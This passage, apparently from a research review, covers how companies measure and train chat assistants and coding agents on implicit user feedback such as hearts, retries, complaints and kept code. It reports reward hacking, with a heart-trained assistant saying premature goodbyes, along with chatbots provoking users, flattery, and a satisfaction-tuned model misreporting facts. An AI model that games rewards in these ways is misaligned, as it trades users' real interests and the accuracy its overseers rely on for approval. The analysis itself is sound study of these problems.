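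On the full test, the small model with both steps reached 0.36. Copying the user's score for the most similar earlier reply reached 0.33, without any judgement of the new reply. Much of the 0.36 therefore probably reflects how generously each person rates rather than how much a particular reply pleased them. Both steps also need past ratings, which most users never give.

The participants spoke Chinese and were mostly students, and all their tasks involved planning, so the results do not show how well a judge would do with, say, programmers. The researchers paid them per conversation and encouraged them to write several messages, so they may have been more patient than ordinary users. On a second collection, where people had rated whole sessions, a version of the judge reached a correlation of 0.28.

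Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, found that simply asking a model for the user's overall satisfaction can be worse than not using a model. Thirteen professional annotators held 223 conversations with assistants about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and rated their own satisfaction from 1 to 4. The researchers compared several ways of predicting these ratings by their root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses:

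| Prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The model's most likely answer | 1.19 |
| The average of its possible answers, weighted by probability | 0.90 |
| The same average rating for every conversation | 0.82 |
| Nine questions combined for each rater | 0.42 |

A judge with a larger error than a constant guess could still be useful if it ranked conversations by how well they went, which a constant guess can't do. This judge barely did, with a correlation of between 0.11 and 0.14 between its scores and the ratings.

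For the last row, the researchers added eight narrower questions about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, then trained a small network to predict each rater's overall score from the model's answers. This halved the error of a constant guess but raised the correlation only to 0.35. These results are hard to reconcile if both were calculated across all conversations together, because halving the error would imply a correlation of at least 0.85. They would be consistent if the network had mainly learned how strict each rater was. Without the adjustments for individual raters, the error rose to 0.60.

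The correlation rose to 0.72 when the network received the raters' own answers to the narrower questions. Overall satisfaction thus depended on qualities that people could name, but the model's ratings of those qualities differed from the raters'. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo, is long obsolete, and a current one might beat the constant guess. Still, GPT-5.4-mini reached only 0.42 in Wang and colleagues' test, even with a record of each user's past ratings.

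### Approval and correctness

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would show only what users liked. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how much users like correct answers. They showed 599 people in the United States replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written both true and deliberately false answers to these questions. Some participants also saw the assistant refuse to answer two or four of the questions.

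On a five-point scale, participants were 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with false ones, and rated the true answers 0.82 points more accurate. Approval therefore carries some information about correctness, even when people do not have the verified answer.

Users liked refusals far less than either true or false answers. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5. The published averages imply that an assistant would raise its rating by roughly 1.6 points if it replaced a refusal with a false answer, twice the gain from replacing a false answer with a true one.

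When refusals were rare, explaining the refusal, for example by saying that the sources conflicted, raised its score to 1.9. Participants who saw two explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied across all the replies they received than those who saw none (3.21 against 3.38).

The experiment exaggerates some features of real use. About half of the answers were false, and participants neither asked the questions themselves nor planned to act on the replies. Every question also had a known answer, so a refusal always withheld something useful. People might accept a refusal more readily if they knew the alternative was an invented answer.

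People often accept wrong answers even when they are trying to catch them. In *HoT* (2025), participants checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with the supporting facts highlighted. They accepted 84% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones, so they were about 1.9 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, such approval raises the chance that a particular answer is right from 80% to only 88%.

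These participants could see everything they needed to check the answer. The highlights made checking faster but also made people more inclined to believe the answer. Seeing a model's reasoning may not help people judge answers either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), people correctly judged whether an answer was right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's justification.

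People mostly ask assistants about things they don't know. They can see whether a reply is clear, confident and complete, but a wrong answer can just as easily have these qualities. People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally spot ChatGPT's mistakes, especially on subjects they knew. Their approval is therefore least informative on unfamiliar subjects, where they depend most on the assistant.

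*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 12 replies with factual claims and found at least one error in 9 of them, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users chose the option with the most mistakes. An expert on Italian comics, by contrast, kept questioning the model until it made something up. Another user dismissed correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda, so disapproval does not prove that a reply is wrong.

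Advice about technology-facilitated abuse, such as a partner's use of a phone for stalking, is a more serious case. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared experts' verdicts on such advice with participants' ratings of how confident they felt about following it and how difficult that would be. The ratings did not differ significantly between replies that experts considered perfect and those with flaws. Agreement among participants was low, so the study might have missed a small difference, but it gives no reason to expect users to notice a flaw that puts them at risk.

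Hashemi and colleagues also compared their raters' satisfaction with an automatic estimate of the share of correct sentences in each conversation, and found a correlation of about 0.2. The true correlation may be stronger because the estimate is imperfect, but the raters were professional annotators discussing a technical subject.

### What averaging can repair

Defenders of these signals can reply that companies usually need to know whether a product is improving or which of two versions is better, rather than whether a particular user was satisfied. Errors in individual labels may cancel out over a million conversations.

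This is partly right. The expected squared error of an average is

bias² + σ²/n

where bias is the systematic error, σ is the size of the random error in one conversation, and n is the number of independent conversations. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports that an automatic judge agreed better with the average of three people's ratings than individual people agreed with each other. The researchers think this is probably because averaging smooths out individual raters' quirks. An average over many users' reactions can be informative for the same reason, and Meta found a link between predicted and live reactions to its assistants.

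The errors of Shi and colleagues' detector almost cancel for satisfaction but not for dissatisfaction. In 1,000 messages, it would report satisfaction in 157, when the true number is 156, because its 83 mistakes are split almost evenly between misses and false alarms. It would report dissatisfaction in 173, when the true number is 297, because it misses far more dissatisfied messages than it wrongly flags. Increasing the sample from 1,000 messages to a million would reduce the random error in the reported share from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.04, but the company would still report 17.3% instead of 29.7%.

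The general relation is

reported share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

The false-alarm rate here is the share of the other messages that the detector wrongly flags, about 4% for dissatisfaction. A company can measure both rates on a sample labelled by people, then solve the equation for the true share. This corrects the total but not the individual labels, and the corrected total will still be wrong if the annotators misread users.

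If a detector's bias is constant, it can still show which of two versions is better. Suppose a new version cuts dissatisfaction from 30% to 20% of messages. The detected rate would fall from 17% to 13%, which understates the improvement but is in the right direction. Now suppose the new version is no better, but its gentler tone leads unhappy users to complain less bluntly, and recall drops from 48% to 35%. The detected rate would again fall from 17% to 13%. A larger test could not distinguish these two cases, but new human labels for each version could.

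Such biases are common enough to matter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, had student annotators rate 112 programming conversations and found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o tended to overestimate satisfaction. SPUR's scores were also biased on these conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with Chatterji and colleagues' paper, reports a similar problem in sorting conversations by purpose. Its classifier found 78% of the conversations in which people expressed themselves, but only 35% of the conversations it labeled this way were correct. At those rates, it would report about 2.2 times the true number (0.78/0.35), however many conversations it processed. The researchers sensibly treat the reported share as an upper bound.

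Collecting ratings from more people does not help if they all overlook the same thing. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had described their distress on Reddit. Some replies endorsed the poster's view of events, for instance by agreeing that someone else was to blame. A majority vote of lay raters detected only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both found. The lay raters also found the model about equally helpful when it wrote as a friend and as a therapist, even though the friend role made it endorse more and the therapist role made it endorse less.

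The same problem affects tests of correctness. Two assistants might each answer 90% of questions correctly, but one refuses the 10% it doesn't know while the other invents answers. If users reacted as Nahar and colleagues' participants did, the assistant that invents answers would score about 0.16 points higher on average. The company might not notice the difference with a few hundred ratings, but with a million it could be almost certain that users preferred that assistant.

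A correction that works for today's assistant may also fail after training. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model for immediate user satisfaction, and the association between its claims and the facts it had been given fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had mostly stopped reporting the facts faithfully, while its grasp of them had not declined as much.

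## Training chat assistants on user reactions

An assistant trained on a user reaction learns to write whatever tends to come before that reaction. This is often a better answer, but it can also be a cheerful goodbye or a provocation that users feel they have to reply to.

### Alexa and the second attempt

By 2019 Amazon's Alexa was learning from users who rephrased their requests. If someone asks for the band Imagine Dragons and the speech recogniser transcribes the request as "play maj and dragons", Alexa can't find the artist. Some users give up or ask for pop music instead, while others repeat the name more clearly and get their song. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from these successful second attempts. The next time the recogniser produces "play maj and dragons", Alexa replaces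 it with "play imagine dragons" before trying to interpret the request.

Amazon used three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. The system groups consecutive requests into one session if they are no more than 45 seconds apart, and labels each session a success or a failure. A session fails if the user interrupts Alexa, for example by saying "stop", or leaves after Alexa could not handle the request. Every other session counts as a success, including those in which the user went quiet.

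The system then counts how often each request follows each other request. The result is an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which users move from request to request with fixed probabilities until they reach success or failure, where the session ends. For a first request s, the system scores every request t that users go on to make:

score(t) = P(success straight after t) × Σₙ Pₙ(t | s)

Pₙ(t | s) is the chance that a user who starts with request s makes request t exactly n steps later. Alexa rewrites s as the request with the highest score, or leaves s unchanged if s itself scores highest.

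In an invented example, half of the users who start with "play maj and dragons" next say "play imagine dragons", which succeeds 90% of the time. Another tenth ask for pop music, which always succeeds. These rewrites score 0.45 and 0.10. The misheard request scores 0 because it never works, so Alexa replaces it with "play imagine dragons".

The same arithmetic can select a rewrite that users settled for. One of the bad rewrites turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request often failed while Amazon was collecting the data, so users asked for something similar. If 5% of requests for the fifth album succeed and 30% of users move on to the fourth and listen to it, the system picks the fourth, which scores 0.30 against 0.05. Those sessions count as successes even though the users didn't get the album they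 first asked for.

Such errors were uncommon. Annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and found 93.4% of them accurate. In a live A/B test lasting more than two weeks, the system cut the rate of defective interactions by over 30%. Three months after launch, Ponnusamy and colleagues counted 11.8 rewrites that significantly improved the original request for every one that made it significantly worse. Amazon used another model to identify defective interactions from the user's words and Alexa's response, so a wrong album that users tolerated would probably also have been counted as a success in this measurement.

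Once the system is running, it also changes the data it learns from. If Alexa rewrites every request for the fifth album as a request for the fourth, the logs no longer show whether the original request would have worked, even after the fifth album becomes available. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), a later Alexa paper, found that ignoring this effect led to both unnecessary and missing rewrites over time. Its method, which tracks how well each rewrite performs, reduced defects by up to 31%.

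### Replies, long replies and joyful replies

When a user rephrases a request, the new wording shows what they meant the first time. Most other reactions indicate only whether a reply went well or badly, and developers have to choose which reaction to treat as success. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several of these choices on one chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million messages that the chatbot sent to the public from August 2022 to January 2023.

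For each desired reaction, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would get it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to a conversation, and the classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply, and a language model checked the chosen reply for undesirable qualities. The table's second column is the share of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the share it lost.

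| Reaction the classifier predicts | Net wins (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Any answer from the user | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| An answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| A non-negative answer of 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| A joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

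Rewarding replies that drew any answer from the user raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, the highest of any reward, and did not please the crowdworkers. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chosen replies provoked users into answering. Rewarding replies that drew joyful answers of at least five words cut the share to 8.5%. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests that each is based on about 200 replies. With so few, the rise could be due to chance, but the fall probably isn't.

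Optimizing for long user replies produced the messages that crowdworkers liked best, even though more of them were unfriendly. A user may write 20 words because the subject is interesting or because the chatbot has annoyed them, and the classifier cannot distinguish these cases by length alone.

Nearly all the classifiers also favoured questions. Ordinary BlenderBot sought information in 32.5% of its messages, which rose to 60% when the reward was a non-negative answer of at least five words. Asking a question, even an irrelevant one, is an easy way to get an answer.

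A low rate of controversy isn't always desirable either. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained to avoid controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or a user's bad day. They also tested only one round of selection. They did not release the new versions to the public, so the study doesn't show whether real users would have replied more often or more happily.

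### Chai: longer chats or returning users

The company Chai ran such a test on an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued that a chatbot made for entertainment should be judged by engagement. Their chatbot, a version of the open model GPT-J trained further on novels, wrote four replies at a time, and a small reward model chose which one to show.

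They trained one reward model to predict that the user would continue, another that the user would not press the button for a different reply, and a third that both would happen. For 30 days, they gave each to a separate group of new users and compared the groups with users of the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Share of replies retried | Users retained on day 30 |
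|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Choosing a reward model by conversation length alone would have meant picking the one that did the least for retention. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the first row is clearly the lowest. The figures are relative changes, so a 30% increase would raise retention from 10% to 13%, for example. Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying level.

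A user who retries is complaining about one specific reply, whereas a user who continues may be enjoying the chat, correcting the assistant or arguing with it. This may explain why avoiding retries retained more users than encouraging them to continue.

In other tests, reward models trained on more data raised conversation length by about 50%. The largest increase Irvine and colleagues report for their overall approach is 70%. But length depended on more than the wording of replies. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%.

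Explicit ratings were weak rewards. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. With so many top ratings, the lower ones carried most of the useful information. A reward model that predicted four stars had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points), but one designed only to avoid one-star ratings increased it by 8.7%.

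### Meta's model of hearts

Chai used reward models to choose among finished replies and left the chatbot itself unchanged. Meta instead trained a version of its general assistant, Meta AI, to write replies that users would react to with a heart. Users can add a heart by pressing and holding a reply, but they do so for only about 0.1% of messages. According to Han and colleagues, hearts are most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

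Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to stay. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active in the second week, adjusting for first-day activity such as the number of prompts. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

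This link between hearts and retention gives little support for training on hearts. People who like the product may both give hearts and come back, without one causing the other. The link is also stated for an increase of ten percentage points, which is a hundred times the average rate if the share means hearts per reply. Meta's largest later increase was 0.028 points, which corresponds to about 0.02% higher odds of retention in the same regression. The published A/B test results cover hearts but not retention.

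The reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Meta trained it on a million examples and raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, because if hearts were very rare in the training data, the model could do well by always predicting none. At the natural rate, collecting 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages.

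In pairs of replies where only one had received a heart, P[Love] scored that reply higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style. It also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users rarely reward them. Filtering unsafe conversations out of the training data hardly helped, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

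P[Love] was much better at predicting reactions to whole versions of the assistant. Han and colleagues took ten versions that Meta had not trained for hearts, used P[Love] to score their replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with changes in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is high. A company could reasonably use such a model, alongside separate checks of accuracy and safety, to identify a release that users will like less.

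### Three weights for a heart

Han and colleagues then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three received rewards for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. The reward for hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version, and 0.3 in the aggressive version. At each step, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

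| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% figure is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

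Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Meta had trained the helpfulness model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference d between two scores into the chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring reply:

P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If this formula holds for the average scores, the baseline's replies would beat the moderate version's about 52% of the time and the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The loss for a typical reply is therefore modest.

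The assistant's tone changed more visibly. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but stayed almost the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained for hearts also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye before the conversation was over. It responded to one user's gibberish with a goodbye and repeated it after each further message. In another high-scoring reply, the assistant answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version and did not consider it to be visibly hacking the reward, although its share of replies with "bye" had nearly tripled.

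Goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% rise in hearts. In the training data, a message with "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. If this still held after training, two more "bye" messages per hundred would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. The warmer tone is a more likely cause of most of the rise.

P[Love] still predicted hearts. Its average score rose from 0.0221 for the baseline to 0.0260 and 0.0293, and live heart rates increased in the same order. But training had weakened the link between receiving a heart and giving a good answer, and the correlation between predicted and actual hearts cannot measure that link.

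### Why hearts taught goodbyes and replies taught provocation

BlenderBot became more controversial when it was rewarded for getting replies from users, and Meta AI became too quick to end conversations when it was rewarded for getting heart reactions. Both results follow from the point in a conversation at which users usually respond in these ways.

If the reward is a reply from the user, the last message of every conversation counts as a failure. Goodbyes are nearly always last, so a classifier learns to score them low and to score questions and provocations high. Rewarding heart reactions instead favors the last message, because people often give hearts when they have what they wanted. Clarifying questions are then at a disadvantage, because the assistant asks them before the user has anything to be pleased about.

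Suppose the spreadsheet user has copied the formula and written "ok". The chances below are invented:

| The assistant's next message | Chance of an answer | Chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|
| "Glad I could help. Have a lovely day!" | 5% | 0.20% |
| "Shall I add up April as well?" | 40% | 0.05% |
| "Nobody serious still uses spreadsheets." | 60% | 0.02% |

Training for answers favours the insult, and training for hearts favours the goodbye. Neither column depends on whether the formula works.

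Goodbyes and heart reactions often appear together in ordinary logs because good conversations tend to end with both. Saying goodbye earlier does not make a conversation good, but a reward model trained on those logs has few examples of premature goodbyes from which to learn to score them low. P[Love] could use the earlier turns to estimate whether a conversation was over, but the repeated goodbyes were most common after unclear messages, when those turns offered the least guidance.

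Rewarding a combination of two reactions rules out some of these shortcuts. Insults may get long replies from users, but seldom joyful ones. A user may like a goodbye but will seldom write five more words after it. This may be why rewarding joyful replies of a minimum length worked well for BlenderBot, and why Chai retained most users when it rewarded continuing without a retry. Flattery could still satisfy both conditions. Under the joy reward, the share of BlenderBot's messages that the language model judged insincere went from 20% to 22.5%, a difference too small to interpret.

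As another remedy, Han and colleagues suggest counting a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high, though they left this for future work. The weighted sum they used lets enough warmth compensate for a less helpful reply. With the proposed rule, answering a greeting with a goodbye would earn nothing.

### A more cautious method for Meta's characters

Meta's later work on a different product, the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, relied less on user reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the underlying model, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. They trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback.

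The predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up agreed closely with annotators' preferences when the researchers compared whole versions. They nevertheless judged such models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons:

- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
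- Users often skip the thumbs-up for a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the model learns to prefer wordy answers to questions.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-playing and making images. A model can therefore predict reactions by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- The model pays too much attention to the user's mood in earlier turns, which the latest reply did not cause.

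Nie and colleagues used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help choose training examples. The assistant writes several replies to a real conversation, reward models score them, and the best reply becomes an example to imitate if its score is high enough. This method is less likely to exploit errors in the predictions than reinforcement learning, which keeps adjusting the assistant towards higher scores. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies.

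That reward could fail too. A reward model for conversations with real users scored Version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. A second reward model, for internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and use per active person fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the assistant into kinds of reply that the first reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

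An assistant can still learn a bias that has been removed from the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The assistant had learned to use them from earlier turns in its training conversations, so the researchers had to remove emojis from those turns too.

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did. Meta therefore achieved its stated goal of raising engagement, but these gains don't establish that users were better off. The version that Meta had ready for the launch scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. Such a drop would matter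 a great deal in a general assistant, though it matters little in a chat with a fictional character.

### Learning from what users write

Unlike a heart or a retry, a written complaint often includes an explanation. Researchers disagree about how much an assistant can learn from written complaints and praise. The clearest success with this kind of feedback comes from a game.

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) showed crowdworkers and a model the same ten tangrams, abstract figures made from simple shapes. The worker described three to five target tangrams, and the model had up to 20 turns to select them. Workers naturally wrote things like "good" or "deselect the last one". After each round of games, an unmodified copy of the model read these messages and labelled each of the model's actions positive or negative. The researchers then trained the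 model on the actions with positive labels and used it in the next round.

The share of games that the model completed rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The experiment used 7,230 games, including those of several less successful variants. To check whether the improvement came from workers learning to give better descriptions, Chen, Gul and colleagues brought back the original model in the final round. It still completed only 33% of its games.

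The variants that also learned from complaints did worse than those that learned only from approval, probably because the model could choose among many actions and a complaint rules out only one of them. Alexa, by contrast, could learn from failures because the user's next request supplied the right answer.

The game also avoids the main weakness of approval as feedback, because the worker can see the targets and immediately check what the model selected. This makes "good" strong evidence of a correct choice. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax law usually can't check the answer this way. The model's gains were specific to the game, and the researchers thought its other abilities had probably declined.

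Shi and colleagues built 20,281 pairs of replies from the dissatisfied messages they had found in WildChat. The worse reply in each pair was the one the user had complained about. GPT-4o wrote the better one, given a summary of what the user wanted and an instruction to keep the reply safe. They then trained three small models to imitate the better replies and to prefer them to the worse ones.

All three improved on public benchmarks. The fairest comparison is with the same models trained on UltraFeedback, a standard collection of requests for which GPT-4o again wrote the replies but no user complaints were involved. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers, corrected for its bias towards long ones:

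| Model | Before training | After training on user complaints | After training on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

Most of the gain appeared with either collection, so it probably came from imitating GPT-4o. The complaints added at most another two points or so, and nothing for Qwen 2. Their advantage was more consistent, at 1.3 to 4.3 points, when each small model wrote its own better and worse replies. Even this advantage may not come from the complaints, because the two collections contain different requests. WildChat's requests come from real users and are much longer.

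Liu and colleagues controlled for this by taking both kinds of request from the same logs. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to a random set of requests, and to requests whose original answers had drawn a complaint. For the second set, it also wrote versions that took the complaint into account. They trained two small models on each set, and on a further one that contained only the original replies, labelled as praised or criticised. The results for WildChat were:

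| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies labelled praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

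Using the complaints gave both models their best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written for testing. On WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users, answers that used the complaints were worse training data than fresh answers to random requests, and Vicuna scored below its starting point. With requests from LMSYS, using the complaints also lowered both models' WildBench scores and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

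The spreadsheet example suggests why. The user mentioned column C only when correcting the first formula. A rewritten answer that uses column C is better for this user, but as a training example it pairs the original request with a detail the request did not contain, which encourages the model to guess. Liu and colleagues similarly propose that WildBench requests tend to state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

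Shi and colleagues' summaries may avoid some of this damage because a summary such as "the user prefers concise and direct answers" applies to many requests, unlike "use column C", which applies to one. They also trained their models to reject the criticised reply, while Liu and colleagues only trained theirs to imitate the new one. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, and the two studies differ in their models, requests and training methods.

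The two chat studies also relied on language models as judges, and on models much weaker than today's. Shi and colleagues drew their test set from conversations in which users had complained. LLaMA 3 trained on complaints beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons on this set and lost 38.8%. When the judge received a checklist of the user's wishes, it won 50.8%. The checklist makes the test more faithful to those users, but it also favors the qualities the training data was built to teach. Neither team tested its retrained models with real users, as Chen, Gul and colleagues did in the game. A live comparison between a model trained on complaints and one trained on random requests from the same logs would measure what the complaints themselves add.

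## Feedback when an agent does the work

A chat user can react only to what the assistant writes. When an agent edits a program or changes an order, the user also has to decide what to do with the result, and that decision is implicit feedback too.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a shop's website refuse expired discount codes. The agent changes 80 lines in three files and reports that the feature works. The developer can respond without commenting on the work at all:

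| Response | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the code | The work was usable | Nobody read it |
| Edits the code | It was nearly right, and the edit shows what was missing | The developer prefers other variable names |
| Undoes the change | The work was wrong | The shop has given up discount codes |
| Interrupts the agent | It was going wrong | The developer thought of a better plan |
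| Takes over | The agent could not finish | Only a last step remained, such as publishing the site |

An edit is especially useful to a company. Like a rephrased request to Alexa, it contains part of the right answer.

### Code that users keep

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that are still in the user's code after fixed intervals. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the rate falls when users have to adjust the code or get the agent to redo it. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message. The company treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a pasted stack trace (the error report of a crashed program) as a reliable sign of failure. The stack trace is better evidence, because a developer who moves on may not have tested the code yet.

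In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much agent-written code survives in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of this code, 59.4% ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. The agents overwrote 8.1% themselves, typically after the user objected. Users discarded 29.8% and rewrote the remaining 3% or so by hand. Some of the discarded code had probably served its purpose, such as a temporary script for locating a bug.

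Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where they wrote part of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better targeted in the vibe coding sessions, or users may have looked at it less closely. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the jointly written ones. The projects may have differed too, so this does not prove that users failed to read the code. But users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where commits had more vulnerabilities per line, which is a serious problem for using the share of code kept as a measure of quality.

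Developers now deliberately leave much code unread. Cursor manager John Gilhuly estimated that 30 to 40% of proposed changes "in Cursor's ecosystem" are merged without human review, according to Arize's *Inside Cursor's agent factory*. If nobody reads a change, its survival shows only that nobody has yet traced a problem to it. Measuring survival over a longer period gives bugs more time to appear, but it also gives developers more time to replace good code for unrelated reasons.

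### Interruptions, objections and approvals

People stop agents for many reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users had received enough help in 7%, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed their requirements in 5%. These last three reasons add up to 19%, so at least that share of interruptions were not complaints about the work. Some of the missing context was presumably something the user had forgotten to mention.

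When a developer stops an agent, their next message often shows whether they are changing the requirement or correcting the agent. For example, "actually, let's hide expired codes instead of showing an error" changes the requirement, while "You're editing the wrong file" is a correction.

In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected in writing after about 46% of prompts. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of all SWE-chat sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so most objections seem to be part of getting the work done. The ratings cover only the sessions that reached the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 if missing abandoned sessions made up a fifth of all sessions and scored zero.

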